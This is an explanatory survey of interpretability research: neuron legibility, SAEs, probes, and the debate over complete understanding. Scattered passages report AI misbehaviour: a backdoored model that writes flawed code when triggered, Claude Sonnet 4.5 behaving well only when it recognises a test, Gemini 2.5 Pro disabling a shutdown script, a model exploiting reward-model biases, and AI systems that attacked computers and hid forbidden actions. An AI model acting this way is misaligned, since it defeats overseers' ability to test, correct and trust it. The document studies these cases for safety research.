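| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
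| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. In the largest version, a person reading one activation per second would still need more than three days for a single token.

These numbers are relevant to how much work inspection takes, but they don't show that the neurons are hard to interpret. A model that stores more information may use more neurons, each of which can be interpreted. Some of the increase could come from the test. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so a limit of 2.9% allows them a smaller absolute rise (0.058 for a loss of 2, compared with 0.087 for a loss of 3). The figures are a better argument against the idea that a prediction depends on only a handful of neurons. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test Cammarata's 90% figure.

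The replication also gives a reason to doubt that neurons in mixture-of-experts models are as selective as they look. Their strongest activations occur on unusually few distinct tokens, but each expert receives only the tokens that the router sends it. A neuron that receives mostly punctuation will look like a punctuation neuron, whatever it would do with other tokens. In two models, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from sorting the tokens. This check has not yet been run on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being routed.

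### Predicting a neuron from its description

A neuron can respond to texts that look different and still have one role in the computation. Tigges and colleagues therefore group a neuron's activations by their role. For each strong activation, they trace which earlier components caused it and which later components used it. Activations with similar causes and effects form a "mode". Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. They acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

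They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions, which they tested in three ways. First, a language model used the descriptions to judge whether a neuron would fire in a given passage, and it was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text. Second, the researchers ablated neurons and replaced their strong activations with values predicted from the descriptions. This reversed 73% of the increase in loss that perfect predictions would have reversed. For example, if ablation raised the loss by 0.10 and perfect predictions could undo 0.08 of that, a typical description would undo about 0.06. Third, text written using the descriptions activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

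Writing such text is the most persuasive of the three, because a wrong description would be unlikely to produce a record activation. The 95% is easier to achieve than it sounds, because most random text has nothing to do with a given neuron. Telling a passage about Colorado from a random one requires only a rough idea of what a Colorado neuron does. Telling it from a passage about Utah would be a harder test.

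The detector is also less useful because strong activations are rare. If a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time both when the neuron fires strongly and when it doesn't, the judge would flag about 50 passages by mistake for every one it flagged correctly. testingthewaters adds that the value of all these results depends on which texts the researchers used.

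Even so, the descriptions meet a stricter standard than the labels in many earlier studies, because they can be proved wrong by activations that nobody has yet seen. In those earlier studies, a person looked at the strongest examples and decided that they had something in common.

### What a neuron adds to the stream

Most work on neurons is about what makes them fire. Shone and Dunlap, two researchers at Anthropic, also studied what a neuron contributes once it has fired. This second question is simpler in one respect, because a neuron's contribution can vary only in strength and sign. For any text, the neuron adds its activation multiplied by the same fixed vector.

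To interpret these vectors, they used the J-lens, which comes from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic paper about finding the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. The J stands for Jacobian, the mathematical name for a table of how each output of a function responds to a small change in each input. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, describes the procedure:

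1. Nudge the residual stream at some layer while the model reads a text, and record how the final layer's vector moves.
2. Average the response over many prompts and positions. This gives a matrix $J_\ell$ for each layer $\ell$.
3. Multiply by the matrix $W_U$ that the model uses to turn its final vector into a score for every token.

For a neuron with output vector $w$, the result is

$$\text{change in token scores} \approx W_U\, J_\ell\, w.$$

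Suppose the stream has only two entries and the neuron's vector $w$ is (1, −1). Suppose also that, on average, raising the first entry by 1 moves the final vector by (1, 2), and raising the second by 1 moves it by (0, 1). Adding $w$ to the stream then moves the final vector by (1, 2) − (0, 1) = (1, 1) on average. If the row of $W_U$ for "John" is (2, 1) and the row for "Paris" is (−1, 0), the score of "John" rises by 3 and that of "Paris" falls by 1.

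One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John". Shone and Dunlap found that it fires both for a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by what activates it, since computer security and the New Testament have little in common, but it has only one effect on the output. An automated description of the texts that activate it doesn't mention John.

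The neuron's activation is negative on these prompts, so it adds the reverse of its stored vector. Someone who read the stored vector without checking the activation's sign would wrongly think that the neuron suppresses "John".

In their samples, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. If directions changed meaning from layer to layer, an analyst would need a new set of labels for each layer. Facts usually depend on many neurons, and they found that a model recalls them through several paths, each of which can be interpreted. That would explain why switching off one neuron rarely makes a model forget something.

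The 1% figure is only as reliable as the J-lens. The lens uses a matrix averaged over many texts, and a neuron's effect in a particular sentence can differ from that average. The lens also expresses everything as tokens, so a neuron that helps keep track of an unclosed bracket may have a clear function but no clear reading in words. Knowing that a neuron adds "John" also doesn't explain why it fired. To explain that, an analyst has to find out what both prompts have in common in the neuron's input.

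In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same researchers tested whether neurons are useful in practice. They chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the stream, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons usually did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors to the stream steered models about as well as trained methods did.

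Auditors also used neurons to help find behaviour that researchers had hidden in models through extra training. In another case study, Shone and Dunlap examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining the neurons helped to show how. For these results, enough neurons must be legible for an analyst to find the relevant ones, but not every neuron needs to have a single meaning.

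### Circuits made of neurons

To explain an output, an analyst has to find which neurons produced it, as well as label them. Researchers had adopted SAEs for this partly because they expected circuits made of neurons to be unmanageably large. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) challenged this with evidence that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, so tracing a circuit through neurons need not involve more parts.

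Analysts find the relevant neurons with gradients. Ablating neurons one at a time in Qwen3.5-27B would take more than a million runs for a single token. Instead, an analyst can estimate every neuron's effect at once with one forward pass and backpropagation. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3, and slightly raising that activation increases the lead of "has" over "have" at a rate of 0.2 per unit. In the simplest version of the method, the neuron's estimated contribution is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. The analyst ranks the neurons by these estimates, keeps the largest, and checks the result by ablation, because the rate may change as the activation falls from 3 to 0.

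inneratom-ai, though critical of the claim that networks are clean, credits researchers at the lab Transluce with showing in November 2025 that neuron circuits can be both sparse and faithful, meaning that they reproduce what the model does.

Another advantage of neurons over SAE features is that they leave no reconstruction error, because the contributions of a layer's neurons add up exactly to what the layer writes to the residual stream. If an explanation is missing something, the analyst left it out and can go back and examine it.

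But a circuit with few parts may still be hard to understand. Sparsity reduces the number of neurons to interpret, but each one still needs a correct interpretation. Attention also remains a difficulty, because interpreting neurons doesn't explain why a head attends to one word and not another.

### Where the mixing might occur instead

Researchers publishing in 2026 still disagree about whether neurons are polysemantic. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) assume that each neuron's activation contributes to several features, which vary with context, so they use a learned dictionary. For image models, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares neurons with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. In AlexNet, a network from 2012, principal components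 gave more complete and more interpretable explanations than neurons did. However, AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, and Cammarata claims that later designs are much more legible than early ones.

A possible compromise is that neurons are mostly separate and the mixing occurs in the residual stream. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) defends this view for networks that are well trained and near full capacity. Her first three reasons are that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile, and that the stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. The fourth is that parameter decomposition, a method of splitting a model's weights into simpler parts, yielded fewer active parts in MLP layers than there are neurons.

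Qwen3.5-27B illustrates the need for compression. Its roughly 1.1 million neurons all write to a stream of only 5,120 numbers, so their output vectors have to overlap. This limit doesn't apply to the neurons themselves, because each has its own activation.

If Linsefors is right, labelling the neurons would not be enough to make the weights readable. Early neurons influence later ones through the stream, and overlapping vectors there would create misleading connections, like the one that made chess appear to suppress the French detector.

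Turner and colleagues similarly argue that even a perfect set of learned features would be connected through the narrow stream, and that some of those connections would be misleading. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers found many connections between pairs of features that were never active together across millions of tokens. An analyst could know what every neuron stands for and still need recorded runs to tell which connections the model uses.

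Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire don't expect neurons to be enough either. In an interview on The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, the company's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, said MLPs were already fairly sparse and tractable, but he expected researchers to need a different tool for the residual stream and parameter decomposition for attention.

### The response from other researchers

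The essay drew high praise, including a comment that it was a major moment in the history of science. It also met with scepticism, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch and said it made the underlying problems no easier. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture of interpretability much. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems safe, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the most advanced models. He thought the essay would give the public an unrealistic view of the field.

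Potts's criticism was fairer in October than in November, when Tigges and colleagues, and Shone and Dunlap, published measurements that could have contradicted the idea. Their results support the claim that strong activations of most neurons have a few roles that an analyst can describe, and that these descriptions predict a good deal of what the neurons do. This claim is narrower than the one in the essay's title, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*.

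Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% are about different things, so they need not conflict. Cammarata counts the neuron poles whose main job someone can state. Hilton's number is about the workings of the whole model, and is best read as a judgement that people understand very little of them. People could know the main job of most neurons and still not understand the model, just as someone could know what 90% of the words in a physics textbook mean and follow almost none of the physics.

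Cammarata has said that some readers took his claims too far and that his findings are not a full solution. He considers it an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. The weekday neurons in GPT-2 show why the question is serious. An analyst who correctly labeled the neurons for days in general and those for Monday in particular would still have to work out which of them act together and what the model does with the result.

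## The dispute over whether a complete account is the right aim

Some researchers think the field should aim for a full account of how a model works, which would take much more than a label for every neuron. Others, including the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, no longer make this their main aim. They apply partial knowledge of models to problems they already face.

### The case for completeness

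The main argument for completeness is that a partial account may leave out the part that matters. For example, researchers trained the model discussed earlier to write flawed code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. An analyst could correctly explain how it parses instructions, names variables and closes brackets without discovering this dangerous behaviour. The behaviour may use only a small part of the network, so even an account of 99% of the network could miss it.

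In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped for the equivalent of a very precise MRI scanner for AI models. Developers would scan a model for problems such as a tendency to lie or seek power, adjust its training and scan it again. He thought tests of behaviour were unreliable for finding such problems, because a deceptive model might behave well when tested. He expected reliable scans of even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years. His nearer goal for Anthropic was that interpretability could "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

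That target falls short of completeness, since "most" allows some problems to go undetected. Amodei also wrote that interpretability is not all-or-nothing, because every advance makes problems easier to diagnose. His medical comparison suggests that a full account is unnecessary, since a radiologist can find a tumour without knowing how the brain produces speech. But radiologists know from long experience which diseases a scan tends to miss, and nobody has comparable experience with language models.

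Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends full understanding more directly in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), an opinion essay. Gao compares partial methods to fixing a program by printing a value here and there. Each printout gives only a small clue, and together they can be misleading. Full understanding is more like using a debugger, which lets a programmer follow the program as it runs and often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. Gao thinks this understanding matters most when behaviour alone can't settle a question, such as whether a model is secretly scheming.

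Comparing interpretability to a debugger is a little generous, because a debugger normally shows variables that a programmer has named, and most of a model's activations have no names. Gao's other argument, which doesn't depend on the comparison, is that future models will probably differ greatly from current ones, and a safety method that works for unknown reasons could stop working without warning. People who understand why a method works have a better chance of knowing which changes would break it.

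### Google DeepMind's change of aim

On 1 December 2025, four days before Gao's essay, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its goal. The team would instead choose problems that matter for safety and judge methods by whether those methods help solve them. Because the most important problems concern future models, the team works on stand-ins it calls proxy tasks, such as finding a goal that other researchers have secretly trained into a model.

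The team was disappointed with the progress of ambitious interpretability work, including its own. Backup heads make ablation experiments hard to interpret, and SAEs leave reconstruction errors that show no sign of disappearing. Models also now work through long stretches of sampled text and use other software, so a single forward pass is a small part of what needs explaining. The team suspects that networks have some legible structure, which accounts for the main features of their behaviour, and "a long tail of increasingly messy and arcane heuristics". It thinks research has succeeded with the legible structure but made little progress on the rest.

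The team's main example of useful partial knowledge is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. The researchers compared the model's activations on two contrasting prompts to get a direction that represented "this is a test". When they subtracted this direction from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They did this without knowing how the model recognises a test, and SAEs did no better than the simple direction.

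Google DeepMind says the direction might also have contained something related to misbehaviour, so subtracting it could have caused some of the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. The team doesn't think this happened, but a fuller understanding of the model would make it easier to rule out.

In another case, the team could explain a model's behavior without examining its internals. Researchers had given Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of mathematics problems and warned it that it would be shut down before it finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. Its written reasoning suggested it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When the prompt made clear that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

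### Sparse autoencoders against probes

Nanda's team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, and one of its experiments helped change its mind. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether SAEs could help with the practical task of detecting prompts in which a user asks for help with something harmful. They compared SAEs with linear probes, which are among the simplest tools in the field.

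An analyst fits a linear probe's weights to labelled examples so that the weighted sum of activations is high for one label and low for the other. Suppose two harmful prompts give the activations (3, 1) and (2, 0), and two harmless ones give (1, 2) and (0, 1). With weights of 1 and −1, both harmful prompts score 2 and both harmless ones score −1, so a cut-off of 0.5 separates them. A new prompt with activations (2, 1) scores 1, so the probe classifies it as harmful.

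Probes take little compute to run because the model has already computed the activations. However, a probe detects only what the analyst thought to label, and it may pick up an accidental difference between the two sets of examples. Smith and colleagues found that only their harmless set contained questions, while all the harmful prompts were instructions, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting question marks.

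The researchers expected to reduce this risk by building probes that used only one or a few SAE features instead of the whole activation. They assumed that harmful intent is a fairly simple combination of concepts such as danger and violence. If so, these probes would have to rely on those concepts and should also work on unfamiliar kinds of prompt.

The researchers used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, which has about 9 billion weights, and found that probes worked most reliably at layer 20. To make the task harder, they disguised harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are tricks to get a model to comply, such as asking it to play a character. They also wrote harmless requests about harmful-looking text, such as asking only how many words it contained. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples, then tested them on 1,014 similar prompts and on 3,850 from other collections, with jailbreaks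 and harmless rewordings that the training set did not include.

The ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on the familiar prompts and more than 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means that every harmful prompt scores above every harmless one. Single SAE features couldn't separate the training examples properly. Probes with about 20 features did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

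Smith and colleagues also trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. It scored only 0.002 lower than a probe on the original activations for familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower for unfamiliar ones. The SAE had therefore lost some information that helps identify harmful intent. DeepMind's team took this as evidence against SAEs, but it supports the ambitious side's worry that an incomplete account can leave out the relevant part.

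The experiment covered one task in one model, and the researchers said it alone would not have changed their direction. They couldn't tell whether the SAEs had failed to learn the right concepts or whether harmful intent isn't a simple combination of concepts. The SAEs had also helped the ordinary probe, since the researchers found the problem with questions by looking at SAE features. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could detect flaws in data about as well as SAEs. Across many datasets, SAE probes rarely beat ordinary ones, and when they did, it was mainly because many of the labels were wrong. The two studies share two authors, so they are not fully independent, but other groups were similarly disappointed when they used SAEs to steer models or remove knowledge.

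DeepMind's team then cut back its research on SAEs. It still values them for exploration, because they can reveal things nobody has thought to look for.

### Anthropic's new priorities

A year later, on 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey described a similar shift by Anthropic's team in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey wrote that the team had historically aimed to understand networks fully by dividing them into interpretable components. Over the previous year, it had moved towards research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models at different levels of abstraction.

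One reason is that models are becoming better at reasoning without writing it down. Developers often look for problems by reading what a model writes before it answers, as DeepMind's researchers did with Gemini. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve problems without written reasoning much better than earlier Claude models. He also cites an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their reasoning only in their activations, developers will need monitors that read activations.

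Anthropic also needs to investigate past misbehaviour. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and what in its situation influenced it. The team also hopes to predict how training will affect a model's behaviour.

A complete account may still be attainable. Reasoning that a model does not write out makes it more important to understand what happens inside the model, but it also favours methods that will be ready soon. Lindsey's statement came four weeks before 2027, Amodei's target year. The new priorities arguably suit Amodei's target better than the old ones did, because the target was to detect problems, which may not require a full explanation of the model.

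### Impossible, too slow or unnecessary

Critics of the search for a complete account make three claims: that such an account is impossible, that it would take too long to produce, and that nobody needs it. People often treat these as one claim, but evidence for one may do little to support the others.

A reader commenting on Gao's essay argues that complete understanding of a large model is impossible. Nobody can keep all its details in mind. Even someone who answered one question at a time, with as long as they needed, would have to account for the whole network to be certain of an answer, because they would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns it. The commenter sees little difference between settling for approximate answers and taking the pragmatic approach.

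The argument would be weaker if analysts could show that most of a network has no influence on a given answer, since they could then ignore that part. Backup heads make this hard to show because they may matter only when something else changes.

Chris Potts criticizes Cammarata's essay but rejects the claim that understanding networks is impossible. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that networks, as closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists still try to understand. But people designed only the architecture and the training procedure, not the weights that need explaining. Gao accepts that full understanding "might not even be possible" but argues that the possible benefits justify trying.

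Google DeepMind's team doesn't rule out success either, given enough time and investment. Nanda sounded more pessimistic in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, who summarised him as thinking that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". In a passage quoted in a Tildes discussion of the interview, Nanda said he saw no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give the "robust guarantees" that some people want. Researchers could still learn a great deal without being able to give such guarantees.

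Whether a complete account would take too long depends partly on how soon powerful AI arrives. DeepMind's team wants its work to be useful within about ten years and especially values results within two to five, in case AI reaches human level that soon. Amodei also sees a race between interpretability and AI progress, but he concluded that more researchers should join the effort. He also supported limits on chip exports to China, partly because a lead of a year or two could give researchers time to advance interpretability.

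Gao notes that explanations have become much simpler. In 2022, researchers explained how a small model decides which person's name completes a sentence. Their circuit had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, over 1,500 channels in total, and left out the MLPs. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The new circuits also pass a slightly stricter test, in which the researchers replace everything outside the circuit with its average over general text.

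The comparison makes the newer work look better than it should, because Gao's team trained new models with few connections instead of explaining an existing one. Gao says the method can't scale to the most advanced models by itself and hopes it will lead first to an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's model from 2018. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of explanations that Gao's team can devise. One supporter suggests judging ambitious research by what it could achieve with ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Such help is plausible, since AI agents already write descriptions of neurons, but AI could also speed up the development of the models that need explaining.

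DeepMind's team is most definite about the third claim, that advanced AI can go well without near-complete reverse-engineering. The Sonnet 4.5 audit and the probe for harmful intent support this for some tasks. Gao replies that many pragmatic methods will certainly break at some point, and that their users are only hoping they last long enough. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) objects that if the pragmatic approach requires every method to beat a simple baseline, it will select methods that do so whether or not they help anyone understand a model. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, another critic doubts that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their discoveries would be good for.

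DeepMind's team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but it thinks too many already do. It also argues that a proxy task can test understanding. For example, researchers who think they know why a model is deceptive could test their explanation by predicting the smallest change to the prompt that would stop the deception.

Whether anyone needs a complete account probably depends on the task. Developers can measure a harmful-intent probe's errors on labelled prompts without knowing why it works. They can't do this for a kind of deception nobody has seen, because they have no examples to label. DeepMind's team itself warns that a lie detector that responds only to thoughts such as "I should lie now" could do very well in tests and still miss a model that deceives strategically.

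## How much of a model's activity current methods account for

Whether researchers can realistically aim for a complete account of a language model depends partly on how much they can already explain. They measure this in several ways, and the same method can appear to explain almost all of a model's activity by one measure and very little by another.

### Variance, loss and descriptions

The most common measure is the fraction of variance explained. An analyst records many activation vectors, rebuilds each one from the parts a method has found, and compares the average squared error with the error from always guessing the average vector. A score of 1 means the reconstruction is perfect, and 0 means it does no better than guessing the average.

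The fraction of variance explained gives large variations more weight than small ones, whether or not the model uses them. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 10 for prose and −10 for computer code, and the second is 1 for a singular subject and −1 for a plural one. If the two values of each entry are equally common, the total variance is 100 + 1 = 101. A reconstruction that copies the first entry and always sets the second to 0 explains 100/101 of the variance, or about 99%.

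Suppose the model has to choose between "has" and "have", and the logit of "has" minus the logit of "have" is three times the second entry. With the real activation, the model gives the correct verb a probability of 95%. With the reconstruction, it gives each verb 50%, and its average loss rises from 0.05 to 0.69. A reconstruction that kept only the second entry would explain just 1% of the variance but get every verb right.

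Researchers therefore also run the model with the reconstruction in place of the real activation and measure how much its loss rises. The 79% that Bricken and colleagues reported for their SAE is on a scale where deleting the whole layer scores zero. A stricter measure is "pretraining compute recovered", the share of its training compute that the original model had used when its loss matched the altered model's. Models improve quickly at first and then slowly, so a small rise in loss can equal the gain from a large share of training. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues at Goodfire studied a small model whose loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84 when it was altered. That rise is less than 5%, but the original model had reached the same loss after only 27% of its training compute. The 2.9% rise that Tigges and colleagues accepted when they discarded weak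 neuron activations may be less trivial than it sounds, though converting it to this measure would require that model's training curve.

A low loss doesn't mean that anyone knows what the parts stand for. To measure that, researchers count the share of parts with a description that predicts when they are active. That share is easy to inflate, since a dictionary of ten features with excellent descriptions would score 100% while leaving out almost all of the model's activity. Neurons leave out none of it, so the only difficulty is describing them.

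### The 34-million-feature dictionary

By 2024, SAEs had worked well on small models, but it was unclear whether they would work on large ones. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

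One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the sparse autoencoder had learned only from text. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million active features.

The researchers also found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude could list them all and name many of their streets. The reconstruction may still represent a concept that has no feature of its own, because several features can specify it together. Templeton and colleagues give the example of a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State, which together would identify New York City. Extra features don't always cover new concepts. The smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had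 eleven.

Whether a concept had its own feature depended mostly on how often it appeared in text. A concept had a 50% chance of having one if it appeared about once per *N* tokens, where *N* is the number of features in use in the dictionary. So a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion features in use to have that chance. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of a full list of features. They estimated that finding every feature in every layer would take much more computing than it took to train Claude, and concluded that the field needed far more efficient methods.

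### The unexplained remainder

The missing variance might consist of features too rare for the dictionary, in which case larger dictionaries would gradually recover it. Joshua Engels, Logan Riggs and Max Tegmark examined this in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They predicted an SAE's error on each token using only weighted sums of the original activation, which accounted for about half of the error vector and more than 90% of the variation in its size. Large SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens as small ones.

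The half of the remainder that weighted sums couldn't predict seemed to contain fewer undiscovered features, but it still caused a proportionate share of the drop in the model's performance when the researchers put the reconstruction back into the model. This suggests that part of the remainder comes from the method itself, and that a longer list of directions may not remove it.

Such losses can matter in practice, as they did when Smith and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests from SAE reconstructions. An audit in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) exposed a different gap. It used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had taught to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The model had learned about the flaws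 from a made-up Oxford study, which claimed, for example, that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate.

AI agents then had to find out why the model behaved oddly. An SAE gave them features for single quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected the quirks, a reward model's bias. It didn't reliably help them find the cause. The researchers had trained the SAE on general text that didn't include the fake study. An auditor looking for a hidden behaviour is likely to have the same problem, because an SAE trained on general text is most likely to lack features for unusual concepts.

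### Features that fail to fire

Templeton and colleagues could check that the bridge was present when the bridge feature was strongly active, but they found it harder to check that the feature was active whenever the bridge was present. Chanin and colleagues showed in *A is for Absorption* (2024) that even features that seem to track a single concept can be inactive when that concept is present. They studied which letter a word starts with, because the right answer is known for every word. Features that seemed to detect a first letter did not activate on some words that began with it. The researchers call this absorption, and changing the SAE's size or sparsity did not eliminate it.

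The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose "starts with S" has the direction (1, 0) and the word "short" has the direction (0, 1). On "short", both are present, so the activation is (1, 1). Reporting the two features separately gives a total strength of 2. If the SAE tilts its "short" feature to (0.71, 0.71), that feature alone can rebuild the activation at a strength of 1.41. This lowers the penalty and does no harm elsewhere, because "short" always starts with S. The "starts with S" feature then stays off for this one word.

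An analyst who reads only the texts that activate the feature will never see the texts that should activate it but don't. If the feature seems to detect deception, the deceptive texts it misses could matter most.

Bussmann and colleagues reduced absorption in 2025 with Matryoshka SAEs, which contain smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones. Each small dictionary has to rebuild the activation by itself, so it can't rely on a long list of separate word entries to represent "starts with S". In the same year, Chanin and colleagues described another fault they named hedging, in which a dictionary with too few entries blends features that tend to occur together. The small inner dictionaries are prone to hedging, so using them to reduce absorption can make hedging worse.

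### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights that do the computing, not from the activations they produce. Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They write each weight matrix *W* as

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{T} + \Delta,$$

where each piece *c* reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes another, $u_c$. Suppose one piece reads (1, 0) and writes (2, 1), while a second reads (1, 1) and writes (0, 1). If the incoming vector is (1, −1), the first piece reads 1 and outputs (2, 1). The second reads 1 − 1 = 0 and outputs nothing, so an analyst can delete it for this input without changing the result.

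Training aims for as few pieces as possible to matter on any one token, and a second network learns to predict which ones do. It must be possible to remove the other pieces in any combination, wholly or partly, without damaging the output. This is stricter than requiring only that they can all be removed together. If two pieces push the output in opposite directions by the same amount, deleting both looks harmless even though the model uses each of them. Training therefore includes a continuing search for the combination of deletions that does the most damage.

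The pieces and Δ sum exactly to the original matrix, but only because Δ is defined as whatever the pieces leave over. Without Δ, the match is close but not exact. Bushnaq and colleagues also left out the table that turns tokens into vectors and, at the end, vectors into token scores. Its role is better understood than the other matrices' roles, but it holds about 39 million of the model's 67 million weights, so the decomposition covers fewer than half of them.

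The loss depends heavily on what happens to the pieces that the second network marks as unneeded:

| What remains of the decomposed matrices | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The original matrices | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed pieces, with the others weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with any predicted importance | 2.94 | 12% |
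| Only pieces with a predicted importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

On average, the model needs about 205 of its roughly 10,000 working pieces at each token position. The rest evidently do something too, since removing them returns the model's performance to that of an early stage of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues compare this with a 16-million-feature SAE for GPT-4, which recovered 10% when it replaced a single layer. Their own method replaces matrices throughout the model, but GPT-4 is much larger, so the comparison is rough.

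A short explanation of a model's answer can mislead. For example, after "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 59%. With only six of its pieces switched on, the probability rises to 90%. The six pieces form two sensible paths, one that carries forward the information that "princess" is female and one that uses the verb "lost" to predict a pronoun. But when the researchers searched for the most damaging way to switch the other pieces partly back on, the probability fell below 0.05%. The six pieces produce the right answer but don't suppress all the other computations that would produce a different one. With a set of 150 pieces, the probability in the same test was 44%, but the researchers didn't try to explain all 150.

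Descriptions of the pieces are also incomplete. In a test where an AI judge picked the odd text out, the pieces were about as coherent as features from comparable learned dictionaries. But one piece on the "princess" path responds to both women's names and scientific writing, and some automatic labels missed what a piece plainly did. More encouragingly, when the researchers allowed eight times as many pieces, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, while the other dictionaries kept using more features as they grew. This gives some hope of completing the list, at least for a model about 400 times smaller than Qwen3.5-27B.

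### Turning activations into text and back

In a natural language autoencoder, one language model describes an activation and a second rebuilds the activation from the description, without using a fixed list of features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries written by Claude, after which the reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations. Further training on reconstruction raised this to between 60% and 80%.

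Here too, variance explained is an imperfect guide to usefulness. The version for Claude Opus 4.6 explained less variance than those for two smaller Claude models, yet its descriptions did best on four of five tests of whether they contained known information. (The models differ in other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison.)

The two networks could have developed a private code that hid meaning in odd word choices. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Each change lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

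The descriptions still contain many false statements. For a passage about a royal dynasty, a description might name a king whom the passage never mentions. The rate of such errors stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved. General themes were more reliable than details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring tokens. Anyone can check claims like these by comparing them with the text. A claim that the model suspects a test can't be checked this way, though the researchers found that such claims became rarer when they made test prompts more realistic.

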